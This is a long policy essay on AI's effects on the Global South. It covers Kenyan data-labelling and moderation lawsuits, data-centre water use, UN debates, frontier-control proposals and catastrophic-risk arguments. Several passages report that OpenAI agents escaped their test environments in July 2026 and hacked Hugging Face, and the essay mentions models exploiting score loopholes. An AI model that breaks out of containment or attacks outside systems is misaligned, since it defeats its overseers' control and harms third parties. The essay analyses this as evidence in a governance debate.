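Most AI systems learn partly from examples that people have labelled. An annotator marks a shape in a photograph as a pedestrian, or a paragraph as hate speech, and developers adjust the model until its answers match these labels. Content moderators do similar work when they decide whether a post may stay online, and a company can use their decisions to train automatic filters.

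Much of the public evidence on this work concerns a single contractor, Sama, which is based in San Francisco and had a large office in Nairobi. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) reports that Sama provided the bulk of Facebook's moderation for Africa. Sama also labelled text for OpenAI. In January 2023, *TIME* reported that Kenyan workers had read passages about child abuse, murder and self-harm so that OpenAI could build a filter for ChatGPT. They took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, when the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. Under its contracts, OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also had to cover its other costs.

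The main lawsuits are about Facebook. Nothias (2026), in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, describes three of them.

| Who sued | Filed | Main claims | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Motaung, a former moderator | May 2022 | Human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support, union busting | Labour court postponed a ruling in February 2026 |
| 183 former moderators | March 2023 | Unfair dismissal and blacklisting | Labour court postponed a ruling in February 2026 |
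| Two Ethiopians and a Kenyan rights group | December 2022 | Facebook amplified hatred during the Tigray war | Due back in the High Court on 12 November 2026 |

The third case is really about deployment, since the harm came from what Facebook's software showed its users. One of the Ethiopian petitioners is the son of Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor. A group of men shot Amare dead three weeks after the first Facebook post inciting people against him, according to *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026). The petitioners want a $1.6 billion victims' fund.

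In all three cases Meta has spent years arguing that Kenyan courts cannot hear the claims. It said it was incorporated in the United States and Ireland, did no business in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. Judges disagreed. In Motaung's case the court accepted that Meta offers its products in Kenya and earns advertising revenue there. In the moderators' case a judge called Meta their "true employer", partly because they reviewed posts on Facebook's own software. The court also ordered psychiatric care for them in June 2023. Mediation followed and collapsed that October. *Mediation fails between Meta and Kenyan moderators, rights group says* (Obulutsa, Ross and Potter, 2023) put the number of moderators at 184 by then and reported their claim that Sama had dismissed them for organising a union. The Court of Appeal let both labour cases go ahead in September 2024. The postponement reported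 in Capital News' *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry* (2026) followed, and neither case had gone to trial almost four years after Motaung filed.

The courts have ruled on who can be sued but decided little about what happened. The injuries also remain allegations. A 2024 filing alleged severe post-traumatic stress, depression and anxiety among 140 moderators. Another 30 former Meta moderators are suing for 3.6 billion shillings, about $28 million, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

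In 2026 the dispute moved closer to AI. Sama had stopped moderating content for Meta and turned to labelling data. In March, press reports said its annotators had to watch footage from Meta's AI glasses in which wearers used the toilet or had sex. Kenya's data protection regulator confirmed on 31 March that it was investigating privacy violations involving the glasses, according to HapaKenya (2026). The people in the footage may have lived anywhere, including rich countries, so the data and the labour did not necessarily come from the same part of the world.

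Meta ended its contract with Sama in April. Sama had tried and failed to keep the work, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). In November Sama told its creditors that it was liquidating, and blamed the lawsuits (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*). Moderators who win against Sama may now find that it has nothing left to pay them, so it matters far more whether Meta counts as their employer. Later that month The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan campaign group, asked for compensation, investigations and tighter rules on outsourcing. It complained that workers end up pursuing a contractor (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*).

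### Minerals, power and water

AI is linked to mining, but the link is hard to measure. Png writes that technology companies invest in smelters and mining concessions, and that a murky chain of traders and processors lies between a metals plant and a finished laptop. Png names nickel, cobalt and graphite, which are used in lithium-ion batteries. These batteries go mainly into cars and phones, though a European Parliament report that Png cites forecasts that AI will raise demand for these minerals. This evidence does not show that AI accounts for a large share of the damage around a cobalt mine in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

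Data centres need electricity to run their processors and either water or more electricity to cool them. Latin America's best-known dispute over a data centre is in Cerrillos, a district in south-west Santiago. Chile's environmental authorities approved a $200 million Google data centre there in 2020, when central Chile had been in drought for about a decade. Its cooling system would have used up to 169 litres of water a second. Running continuously at that rate, it would have used 14.6 million litres a day, as much as 97,000 people using 150 litres each.

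Residents campaigned against Google's project, and in February 2024 an environmental court in Santiago partly revoked the permit because the assessment had not properly considered how climate change would affect the aquifer. That September, Google announced it would start the application over with an air-cooled design. Air cooling avoids draining the aquifer but usually uses more electricity, which shifts some of the strain from the neighbourhood's water supply to the national grid.

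Google planned the Cerrillos data centre before the chatbot boom, for cloud services of all kinds, and nobody outside the company knows how much of the water would have been used for AI. The wider claim that the South bears most of the environmental burden of data centres is also doubtful. The United States and China host most of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, so most of the electricity and cooling water must come from there. Taking a litre of water from a shrinking aquifer in Chile may do more damage than taking one from the Great Lakes, but that argument applies to any place where water is scarce, including Arizona.

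### The joint statement of July 2026

On 3 July 2026, just before a United Nations meeting on AI governance in Geneva, two coalitions issued the fullest political version of this argument. According to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026), the Forum describes itself as 45 civil society organisations from the Global South, and the Alliance has 26 from Africa, Asia and Latin America. CIPESA's *Joint Statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) gives the full text, which makes five demands:

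- End "AI extractivism". Developers should follow the precautionary principle, which means guarding against serious harm before the proof is complete, and all countries should agree on a minimum standard of dignified work.
- Apply "common but differentiated responsibilities" to international cooperation on AI.
- End corporate impunity, through a moratorium on systems such as remote biometric recognition, social scoring, spyware and autonomous weapons, and through a binding UN treaty on transnational companies.
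- Govern data fairly, by respecting each country's "development sovereignty" over data that crosses borders and each community's right to steward its own.
- Build public computing power, on the model of the European physics laboratory CERN, for researchers in developing countries.

The second demand borrows a principle of environmental law that governments adopted at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992. Under this principle, all countries share responsibility for a common problem, but those that contributed more to it and have more money and technology must do more about it. In the climate treaty, rich countries therefore agreed to cut their emissions first and help pay for others to follow. Lean (2026) explains in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* that the coalitions' version would divide responsibilities between developed and developing countries, with global commitments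 supporting locally led AI infrastructure in the South.

AI has no unit equivalent to the tonnes of carbon dioxide that climate negotiators count, and the choice of unit would determine who pays. Suppose countries funded a $10 billion public computing facility in proportion to the computing power they host. The United States would owe about $7.5 billion and China $1.5 billion. But if they copied the lists in the climate treaty, which place China among the developing countries, China would owe nothing. The coalitions presumably don't want that result, since they blame "US and Chinese" corporations together for the present order, but the statement contains no proposal for avoiding it.

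The evidence best supports the demand for a treaty. Meta's lawyers delayed the Kenyan cases for years by disputing whether a local court could hear them, and a treaty that settled jurisdiction in advance could spare other workers the same wait.

The data demand is vaguer. Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a separate submission, mentions "social licensing", under which developers would presumably need a community's approval as well as a legal right to its data. Speakers of Tigrinya, for example, could bargain for a share of the profits, or they could refuse, in which case machine translation into Tigrinya might stay poor. The demands for public computing power and for respect of "planetary boundaries" conflict in a similar way, because public data centres need cooling too.

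### What the word "safety" would add

The joint statement discusses rights, sovereignty and justice but never uses the word "safety". These harms already have names in labour law, trade policy and environmental law, so it is fair to ask why anyone would call them safety problems.

Some figures support the claim that the safety label brings attention. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Safety research grew from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook ethics research. Only 11% of the safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers.

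The growth is informative, but the gap partly reflects how Silva set up the study. Silva told the models to classify research on harms to people and groups as ethics, and research on misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk as safety. The models would probably have classified a paper on traumatised annotators as ethics even if its title had included the word "safety".

A better answer is that other industries treat harm to workers as a safety problem. A mine that kills its miners is unsafe even if its coal burns perfectly, and inspecting boilers doesn't remove the need to inspect mines. The connection is closer in the OpenAI case, because the workers read about child abuse to help build a filter that would make ChatGPT safer for its users. If a company reported on that filter as a safety measure but left out the harm to those workers, its account would be incomplete.

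The broader definition that Segun and colleagues adopt covers nearly any harm, including damage to a river near a mine. Birhane offers a more useful link between extraction and safety, arguing that imported software stifles local products and leaves countries dependent on foreign ones. The paper cites a figure that 90% of Nigeria's software comes from abroad. If that dependence also means fewer local engineers who can find and fix a faulty system, extraction makes later accidents more likely. This is plausible, and an economist could probably test it, but the figure alone does not show it.

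Against this view, treating these harms as environmental and labour issues has worked so far. An environmental court stopped the Cerrillos design, and labour judges ruled that Meta could be sued in Kenya. An AI safety institute cannot award back pay and has no expertise in aquifers. Calling water use a safety problem might even delay action if officials then argued over which body was responsible.

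That reply is strong for water and minerals. It is weaker for annotation, because labour law in Kenya has moved so slowly and because the harm follows from a decision about the AI system itself, how to get its training data. Treating annotation as a safety issue could help modestly. Frontier developers already publish safety documents when they release a model, and governments could ask them to include who labelled the data, what the workers earned and what counselling they received. A safety institute could check this information without becoming a labour inspectorate.

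### The work also brings income

Png concedes that the outsourcing companies provide jobs, and the 2026 layoffs in Kenya show how much those jobs matter. When Meta ended its contract with Sama, 1,108 people lost their work, with six days' notice according to The Oversight Lab. If Sama is right that lawsuits led to the contract's end, workers who sued over bad jobs contributed to the loss of other people's jobs. Kenya is badly placed to absorb these losses because its outsourcing sector depends on a few foreign clients, according to allAfrica's *Sama to Cut Over 1,100 Jobs in Nairobi After Meta Contract Ends*.

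Sama's explanation serves its own interests, and losing its largest known contract in Nairobi must have hurt the company as well. But even taken at face value, the objection is a reason only against ending the work and does not justify the terms. If Meta had paid for a raise of $2 an hour for all 1,108 workers, each working 2,000 hours a year, it would have cost about $4.4 million a year. Meta's revenue in 2024 was more than $160 billion. Counselling would have added to the cost, but hardly enough to change the comparison.

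Meta could move the work to another country where nobody sues. A government that acts alone to enforce good working conditions risks losing the jobs, so the two coalitions want a worldwide minimum standard for work. In its *Priorities for the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Global South Alliance likewise asks for labour protections and stronger accountability for the companies.

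The income argument is weak outside labour. People whose phones supply data mostly earn nothing from it, and a data centre employs few people once it is built. Yet governments often find the argument persuasive. According to Gathimba, Kenya's government wants outsourcing jobs so much that it has effectively sided with Meta against the people suing the company.

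## The view that exclusion from AI is the larger danger

Many governments think the worst outcome for a poor country is to go without AI, or to have it only on terms that foreigners set. They would make the same choice that Kenya's government made over outsourcing jobs, and on a larger scale. In 2026, Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026), a study of African AI policy, opens with that remark and finds much the same priority in the plans of 13 countries.

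People who hold this view think that lacking AI would harm their countries more than AI itself is likely to. They also suspect that safety rules written by the leading AI countries will keep everyone else behind. Someone could accept the first claim and doubt the second, since a country may lack AI for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Computing power and AI sovereignty

The AI divide is the gap between countries in access to AI and in the capacity to build, test and govern it. Computing power is the easiest part to measure. In 2025, the United States had 75% of the computing capacity in the largest known clusters and China had 15%. All other countries together had 10%, though they have nearly four-fifths of the world's people. Per person, the United States had roughly 140 times as much of this capacity as those other countries. The gap is even wider for the poorest countries, because the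 10% includes Europe, Japan and the Gulf states.

The figures are a better guide to who controls AI than to who can use it, because a bank in Lagos can still rent a model that runs in Virginia. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule on security grounds that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world, including India. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply.

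Episodes like this help explain the appeal of AI sovereignty, a country's ability to control the AI systems, data and infrastructure it depends on. Segun and colleagues argue that Africa has strong historical reasons to want it, because colonial states and later technology companies undermined the sovereignty of African peoples.

But access and sovereignty often conflict. Renting a foreign model is the quickest way to get a good one, but it leaves the renter dependent on the provider. Full sovereignty would take chips, data centres, electricity and engineers that few countries have. As a compromise, a health ministry could download a small model and run it on its own computers, where no foreign company could withdraw it. But in the health comparison by Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, models of that kind did far worse in Hausa than the frontier model, so a malaria patient would have been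 safer using the frontier model, even though Nigeria has less control over it.

### What governments said in September 2026

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the United Nations General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, compared with five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

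Nigeria argued bluntly against putting risk first. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," said Vice-President Kashim Shettima, delivering President Bola Tinubu's address. In the text, published by Premium Times as *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)* (2026), Tinubu compares AI to a knife, which can kill in an attacker's hands and save a life in a surgeon's. He attributes much of the anxiety about AI to distrust between people and invites the world to work with Nigeria's young engineers and entrepreneurs.

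The knife comparison fits misuse of AI, and it fits the use of AI by welfare offices and lenders, which worries critics such as Orembo. It does not fit AI that acts against its users' instructions, because a knife does not act on its own. That July, according to the Center on International Cooperation, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

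Pakistan took a more careful line. Ishaq Dar, the foreign minister, told the Security Council on 23 September that humans must stay in control of AI and be able to limit how fast its abilities grow. He then warned that efforts to control the pace of frontier AI could become a new form of gatekeeping. If a few countries set the pace while restrictions hold the others back, a safety agenda could turn into "a strategy of technological exclusion", in the wording of Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). The complaint predated that summer's incidents. A year earlier, Pakistan had told the United Nations that AI must not become "a tool of coercion", according to Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter* (2025).

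*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects the positions of 11 governments. The table lists nine of them and adds whether each country was among the first to sign a call by Finland and Norway to control frontier models, issued the day before the debate opened.

| Government | What its speaker asked for | Signed the call at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Partnership and investment, without "paranoia" | No |
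| Pakistan | Human control of AI, without gatekeeping | No |
| India | Each nation's right to its own models and strategies | No |
| Bangladesh | Technology transfer, skills and affordable access | No |
| DR Congo | A fund to build capacity, with AI linked to minerals | No |
| South Africa | An African stake in the rules, more processing of minerals at home | Yes |
| Barbados | Rules that every state has had the chance to shape | No |
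| Türkiye | A United Nations convention on AI | Yes |
| Argentina | No preemptive regulation, limited liability, tax incentives | No |

These governments agree that they do not want to be left out, but they agree on little else. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye said a common legal framework was long overdue. Javier Milei of Argentina argued that government control over innovation lets some people limit what everyone else can create. These positions conflict, because the kind of framework Erdoğan wants would presumably regulate some systems before they had hurt anyone. Mia Mottley of Barbados made a procedural demand that is compatible with either strict or loose rules. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended national choice, which is hard to reconcile with any common rule that a country did not choose for itself.

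Two African speakers connected AI to the continent's minerals. Judith Suminwa Tuluka, prime minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals, including cobalt, and said the digital divide must not become an "intelligence divide". Ronald Lamola, South Africa's foreign minister, wanted more of the continent's minerals processed in Africa. The implied bargain is that countries that supply the materials should get a share of the technology. Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, which gives it some leverage, but withholding cobalt would hurt carmakers long before it hurt AI companies. Smelting more ore at home would bring jobs and tax revenue, but it would narrow the AI divide only if the government spent that revenue on computing power or engineers.

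Many of these countries bring an older grievance to the subject. In the same address, Nigeria demanded at least two permanent African seats on the Security Council, with vetoes for as long as vetoes exist. Tinubu complained that Africa fills the Council's agenda but has no permanent member. The Council held its first meeting on the safety of frontier AI the day before Shettima spoke. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reported that the invited speakers included executives from three AI companies. A Nigerian diplomat could reasonably conclude that AI companies had been heard on the subject more easily than most African countries.

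### The Finnish and Norwegian call

The obvious target for the charge of gatekeeping was *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the office of Finland's president published on 21 September. Its signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators given enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to share reports of serious incidents and develop common standards. They also ask United Nations members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

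The call addresses much of the complaint in principle. Its signatories want oversight that does not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, and they ask governments to ensure that countries in all regions have scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. But they promise no money for any of this and name nobody who would provide it.

Support for the call extended beyond the rich North. The first signatories came from 20 countries, including Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye, Kazakhstan, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, and the president of the European Commission also signed. No Latin American or South Asian leader was on that list. The list had grown to 26 countries, including France, by 25 September, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). The United Kingdom, Italy, Poland, the United States and China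 had not signed.

The absences of the United States and China matter most, because so much of the computing power is in those two countries. The call is not binding in any case. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The two countries did reach a narrow agreement on AI incidents, which the Center on International Cooperation treats as one of the main developments of the period. Dar had said that decisions about risks everyone bears should not rest with "a handful of companies or capitals". The agreement between Washington and Beijing is closer to what Dar objected to than the call is, since any government can sign the call.

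### Would slowing the frontier widen the gap?

Whether slowing AI development works as gatekeeping depends on who has to slow down. Suppose developers in a poorer country are three years behind the leading companies. If the leaders pause for a year and everyone else carries on, the gap shrinks to two years. If export rules stop the others as well, it stays at three. If the leaders keep improving their models in private while the rules hold the others back, it grows to four.

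So a slower frontier helps latecomers catch up, as long as nobody restricts them at the same time. Dar objects to the restrictions, and a government that agrees has good reason to want the verification that the Finnish and Norwegian call proposes. Without verification, Pakistan would have to take the leaders' word that they had stopped.

Most poor countries won't build frontier models, so for them a pause would mean waiting longer for better ones. The wait would do real harm if the next model could catch diseases that current ones miss. But they could keep using existing models, and what AI can do for a clinic or a farm often depends more on electricity and trained staff than on having the newest model. The Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu, whom Iluobe and Selvan quote, said in 2025 that Africa should not even talk about AI while it lacks common electricity.

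The thresholds in the call raise a harder problem, because its insistence on testing would conflict with India's insistence on national models. If the institution fixed a capability level in 2027 above which models need outside testing, an Indian company that reached that level in 2030 would face a rule that American companies did not face when they passed it. Letting the threshold rise with the frontier would spare the Indian company, but a model that can help someone make a weapon is just as dangerous in 2030 as it was in 2026, whatever the best models can do by then. Extra money for poorer countries would pay for the tests, which would reduce the conflict but not resolve it.

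There is little evidence that safety rules have already kept poor countries from AI. Dar warned about what could happen. The Nigerian address's passage on finance cites a more ordinary obstacle to development, debt payments that take money from schools, hospitals and infrastructure. The American chip rule of 2025 is probably the best precedent for the fear, though American officials were at least as worried about chips reaching China as about unsafe AI. The rule does show that a powerful government may invoke security to limit what other countries can buy, and may do so without consulting them.

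### What African governments put in their AI plans

Iluobe and Selvan's July 2026 study tests whether speeches like Nigeria's reflect policy. They read 35 speeches, press releases and statements on AI that ten African governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026, along with the AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries and the African Union. They judged each strategy's tone, its emphasis on development, its attention to safety and how much detail it gave on how it would be carried out. They decided there were too few texts to sort by topic with software.

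Development was the dominant theme. Every strategy scored high on it, as did the speeches of every government except Morocco's, which scored medium. Nigeria linked AI to its goal of building a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda presented itself as an AI hub for Africa. Attention to safety varied much more.

| Attention to safety | Strategies | Speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| High | Nigeria, Morocco | Morocco |
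| Medium-high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, African Union | South Africa, Kenya, African Union |
| Medium | South Africa | Nigeria, Ghana, Rwanda |
| Low | Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal, Egypt, Zambia, Benin, Mauritania | Ethiopia, Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire, Uganda |

Seven of the 13 national strategies rate medium or better on safety, so the pattern is less one-sided than the study's conclusion that African governments give it comparatively little attention. Nigeria's strategy includes a formal framework for assessing risk, which makes it one of the continent's more safety-focused plans, even though the Nigerian government denounced paranoia in New York. Politicians also seem to emphasize safety less in speeches than their governments do in strategies. Of the nine countries with ratings for both, four scored lower for their speeches, and only South Africa scored higher. Ethiopia had the largest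 drop, from medium-high to low.

The ratings are the two researchers' own judgements, and the speeches average about three per government, so a single cautious minister could raise a country's rating. The sample also leaves out the many African states that have no AI strategy, where Iluobe and Selvan suspect that attention to safety is even weaker.

They separate "proximate" risks, such as disinformation, biased algorithms and cybercrime, from "structural" ones, which include the concentration of power in a few states or companies, weaker democratic oversight, and advanced systems that pursue goals of their own. The governments' strategies and speeches dealt overwhelmingly with proximate risks. Even the African Union's Continental AI Strategy, which accepts the need for regulation, gave structural risks little attention.

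That finding depends partly on how one reads the plans. Kenya's strategy lists data colonialism and the power of platforms as challenges for government, and both look like cases of concentrated power or technological dependence, which the study counts as structural. The speeches of September 2026, given after the study, repeatedly raised the same worry. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that Yoshua Bengio, addressing the Security Council as co-chair of the United Nations scientific panel, named concentration of power as one of three major threats from frontier AI, alongside catastrophic misuse and loss of control. If concentration of power counts as a safety threat, a minister who complains that a handful of companies control AI is already talking about safety, even if the minister thinks of it as trade or sovereignty. The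 plans do, however, contain little discussion of AI that escapes anyone's control.

Poor countries might be right to leave AI safety until they are richer, since a ministry with too few nurses has a strong claim on any extra money. Iluobe and Selvan reply that many of the harms have already arrived, and that if countries wait, others will settle the standards and infrastructure without them. This reply is strong for disinformation and surveillance, which a government can act on at home. It is weaker for loss of control, because nothing Zambia does alone will change how an American laboratory trains its models. Zambia would have to exert influence through the African Union or an international body, which would require sending representatives but cost less than a national testing programme.

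### China's offer

China addresses these governments in their own terms. In *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report for China's state news agency, Shang and Tan (2026) write that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called at the Security Council for solidarity and for giving development and security equal weight. In 2024 China sponsored a General Assembly resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, and more than 140 countries co-sponsored it. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation (WAICO).

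Pakistan is a founding member of the organisation. Dar told the Council that it was a concrete step towards developing AI "for good, and for all", Geo News reported. A government that joins gets a seat from the start, which it could not get when a few countries set up the network of AI safety institutes. China also benefits from the contrast with Washington. Kratsios told the same meeting that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause, and he offered developing countries no comparable institution.

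Among Chinese companies, Huawei plans to build data centres, Alibaba sells cloud services in South Africa, and Alibaba and DeepSeek publish models that anyone can download. Downloadable models suit a ministry that fears losing access to a rented one. Segun and colleagues warn that Chinese dominance of cloud services makes it harder for African regulators to manage risk and protect sovereignty. They have the same worry about American companies, and mention Microsoft's partnership with G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates.

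A country that moves its records from an American cloud to a Chinese one is just as dependent on its supplier. But having two suppliers who want its business gives it some room to bargain over price, training and where its data are stored. That is probably the best argument for taking China's offer seriously, though it applies only to governments that keep both suppliers interested. WAICO's founder builds frontier models, so members who joined to escape gatekeeping may have to ask whether the organisation would ever restrain Chinese companies.

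### Governments have interests of their own

When a foreign minister says that a country must not be left out of AI, the question is who in the country would benefit. In Iluobe and Selvan's reading, the Ugandan government's speeches were enthusiastic about AI and growth but scored low on safety. Ugandan police used facial recognition from Huawei to track down suspects after anti-government protests in 2020. Many of the people arrested with its help might have preferred that Uganda not have the technology. Activists in Zimbabwe fear that the cameras in Bulawayo will be used the same way. Sovereignty over the technology would not have protected anyone in either place. If the Ugandan police had owned the cameras, servers and software outright, with no foreign company involved, they could have made the same arrests with even less outside scrutiny.

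Other speakers had interests too. Milei wants AI companies to invest in Argentina and offers them low taxes and limited liability for what their AI agents do. An Argentine defrauded by an agent might then have trouble recovering the money. Pakistan has nuclear weapons and a larger, richer rival, India, next door. Both Pakistan and India stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons and denies them to everyone else, so their suspicion of rules that freeze a lead is long-standing. Pakistan's interests can also favour restraint, because a country that expects to lose a race has good reason to want limits on it. In November 2026 it urged the Security Council to curb an AI arms race and to keep decisions on nuclear weapons strictly under human control, according to Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026).

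Officials within one government can also differ. In the week when Shettima dismissed paranoia, Kashifu Inuwa, who heads Nigeria's technology agency, said that new technologies must expand people's abilities and not deepen existing inequalities, Vanguard's *UNGA 81* (2026) reported. Inuwa also asked for inclusion, but he judged it by its effects on people, whereas some of the other speakers would be satisfied with a count of data centres.

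None of this makes the fear of exclusion false. Rich countries have interests too, and American support for chip controls is widely seen as self-interested. The computing figures are the same whoever cites them. But a government's access to AI is a separate matter from its citizens' safety from that government, and ministers have little reason to raise their citizens' safety at the United Nations. A rule could serve both by giving poorer countries cheaper computing power on condition that independent testers could examine the AI systems used by their police and welfare agencies. Kenya and South Africa have signed an appeal for independent evaluation of other countries' frontier models, so they would be obvious governments to ask first whether they would accept it for their own systems.

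## The view that catastrophic risk is the Global South's concern too

Most governments in the Global South do not treat catastrophic risk as their top concern. In *Why is the Global South optimistic about Artificial Intelligence?*, Danish reviewed the United Nations speeches of September 2026 and found that these governments were still much more positive about AI's benefits, despite growing claims of existential risk.

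A small group of researchers from the same countries thinks this optimism leaves out the worst dangers. Several belong to the ILINA Program, which Cecil Abungu coordinates. Abungu studied law in Nairobi, is a doctoral student at Cambridge and has written about traditional African thought on the long-term future, according to LawAI's *Cecil Abungu*. The brief for the program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* invited work on how to make Global South governments more concerned about existential risk from AI, and on what means of influence those governments have. Abungu had already co-written a paper on each question.

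### What poorer countries stand to lose

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, take up the first question. They mean AI that does economically valuable work at least as well as people, which they expected within five to ten years. Their argument has roughly three steps:

1. The worst effects of such AI would cross borders, whoever built it.
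2. Countries with less capacity to respond would suffer more.
3. So these countries have a large stake in prevention, and should act while companies are still developing the technology.

They cite Myanmar as evidence for the first step. Under 1% of people there had internet access in 2011, and about 44% had it by 2020. Foreign platforms arrived with internet access, and people used them to spread hate speech that worsened ethnic violence. It is also difficult to keep a technology out, because users can get round a national block with a virtual private network and the data centres that run the model may be abroad.

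The second step rests on six possible harms.

| What highly capable AI could cause | Why the paper expects worse in the Global South | On the frontier safety agenda? |
|---|---|---|
| Economic decline | Exports depend on cheap labour, which AI could replace | No |
| Deadlier armed conflict | Wars are more frequent, and foreign powers supply weapons | Partly |
| Lasting authoritarian rule | Courts, regulators and civil society are weaker | No |
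| Mass manipulation | People trust AI more and have less schooling | Partly |
| Subordination of local cultures | Models learn mostly Western norms | No |
| Mass death from AI with goals of its own | No special reason | Yes |

So the paper only partly defends the frontier safety agenda, which fully covers just the last row. The second step also fails for that row, because Switzerland's hospitals would not help the Swiss if a misaligned AI killed everyone. Abungu and colleagues instead argue that this would be unjust, because people in the Global South would die from a technology that others had built and mainly profited from.

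The second step is stronger for armed conflict. Some scholars doubt that armed groups in poor countries could get advanced AI weapons, since they lack the computers and expertise. The paper replies that these groups would not have to build the weapons themselves. Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates have already been accused of supplying drones and other weapons to the sides in Sudan's war, and smuggling and falling prices could also help armed groups get AI weapons.

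A less digital country may have less to lose from some cyberattacks, since a hospital that keeps its records on paper can go on working when a network fails. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) offers a better way to think about such differences by separating the hazard, which is the source of danger, from the vulnerability that lets it do damage and people's exposure to both. Its example is the World Health Organization's malaria campaign of 1955 to 1969, which used much the same method everywhere. The campaign succeeded in many regions and failed in Africa, where the hazard was the same but health systems were weaker and malaria was widespread.

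Exposure to AI is growing. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced $50 million to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. But only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. A safeguard that relies on a doctor checking the AI's advice, or on a connection to a monitoring service, may not work in a clinic without reliable power. Ireri and colleagues therefore recommend designs that fail safely when nobody is monitoring them.

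### How large a catastrophe has to be

Frontier developers use absolute figures to define the harms they most want to prevent. Anthropic and OpenAI both refer to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Ireri and colleagues keep the threshold for deaths but replace the dollar figure with 5% of a country's annual output. A loss of $200 billion would be about 150% of Kenya's annual output and 6% of the United Kingdom's. Kenya, which has $10 billion in foreign reserves, would probably need an international bailout lasting decades.

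The difference matters most for smaller disasters. A cyberattack that cost Kenya $10 billion would take nearly 8% of its output, roughly as much as a severe recession, yet it would fall far below the developers' threshold. In São Tomé and Príncipe, Africa's smallest economy, a loss of about $40 million would be comparably severe.

Under a purely relative measure, an AI disaster in the United States could do more than $1 trillion of damage without counting as severe, because American output is around $30 trillion. Developers would do better to add the 5% test to their existing threshold than to replace that threshold with it.

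Ireri and colleagues also keep their list short with two conditions. The harm must be one that would not have happened without frontier AI, and it must come suddenly. A model that helped a militia produce incitement tailored to local ethnic divisions, faster than anyone could respond, might well qualify. A thousand deaths spread over a decade would not, nor would a lender's quiet exclusion of market traders, however many it affected. The militia example is a frontier danger that depends on where someone uses the model, and neither the safety institutes' usual tests nor the critics' lists of everyday harms capture such dangers very well.

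A model trained to maximise a score will exploit loopholes in that score in Lagos as readily as in London, and people who hold this view do not claim that Africa has its own kind of misalignment. But African conditions can expose an existing fault, because the model encounters languages and situations unlike those in its training. An evaluator in Nairobi might therefore find a problem that affects users everywhere, which gives developers a selfish reason to pay for evaluation there.

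### What happened in 2026

In 2024, Abungu and colleagues cited modest evidence for misalignment, namely AI systems that won games by exploiting glitches instead of playing well. The hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents in July 2026 is much stronger evidence, because Hugging Face is a real company that had nothing to do with the test.

The incident directly supports the first step of the argument. Hugging Face distributes models worldwide, including small models that a health ministry might download to avoid depending on a foreign supplier. A failed test in an American laboratory could therefore harm a country that had never bought anything from the company that ran the test.

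The July attack is weaker evidence that AI could cause mass death. It showed that a leading developer can fail to contain its own agents and that those agents could break into a technology company, but not that they wanted power or could have killed anyone. Still, a government that had dismissed loss of control as science fiction in 2024 would have to explain how it now interprets the attack.

### What India or Kenya could do about it

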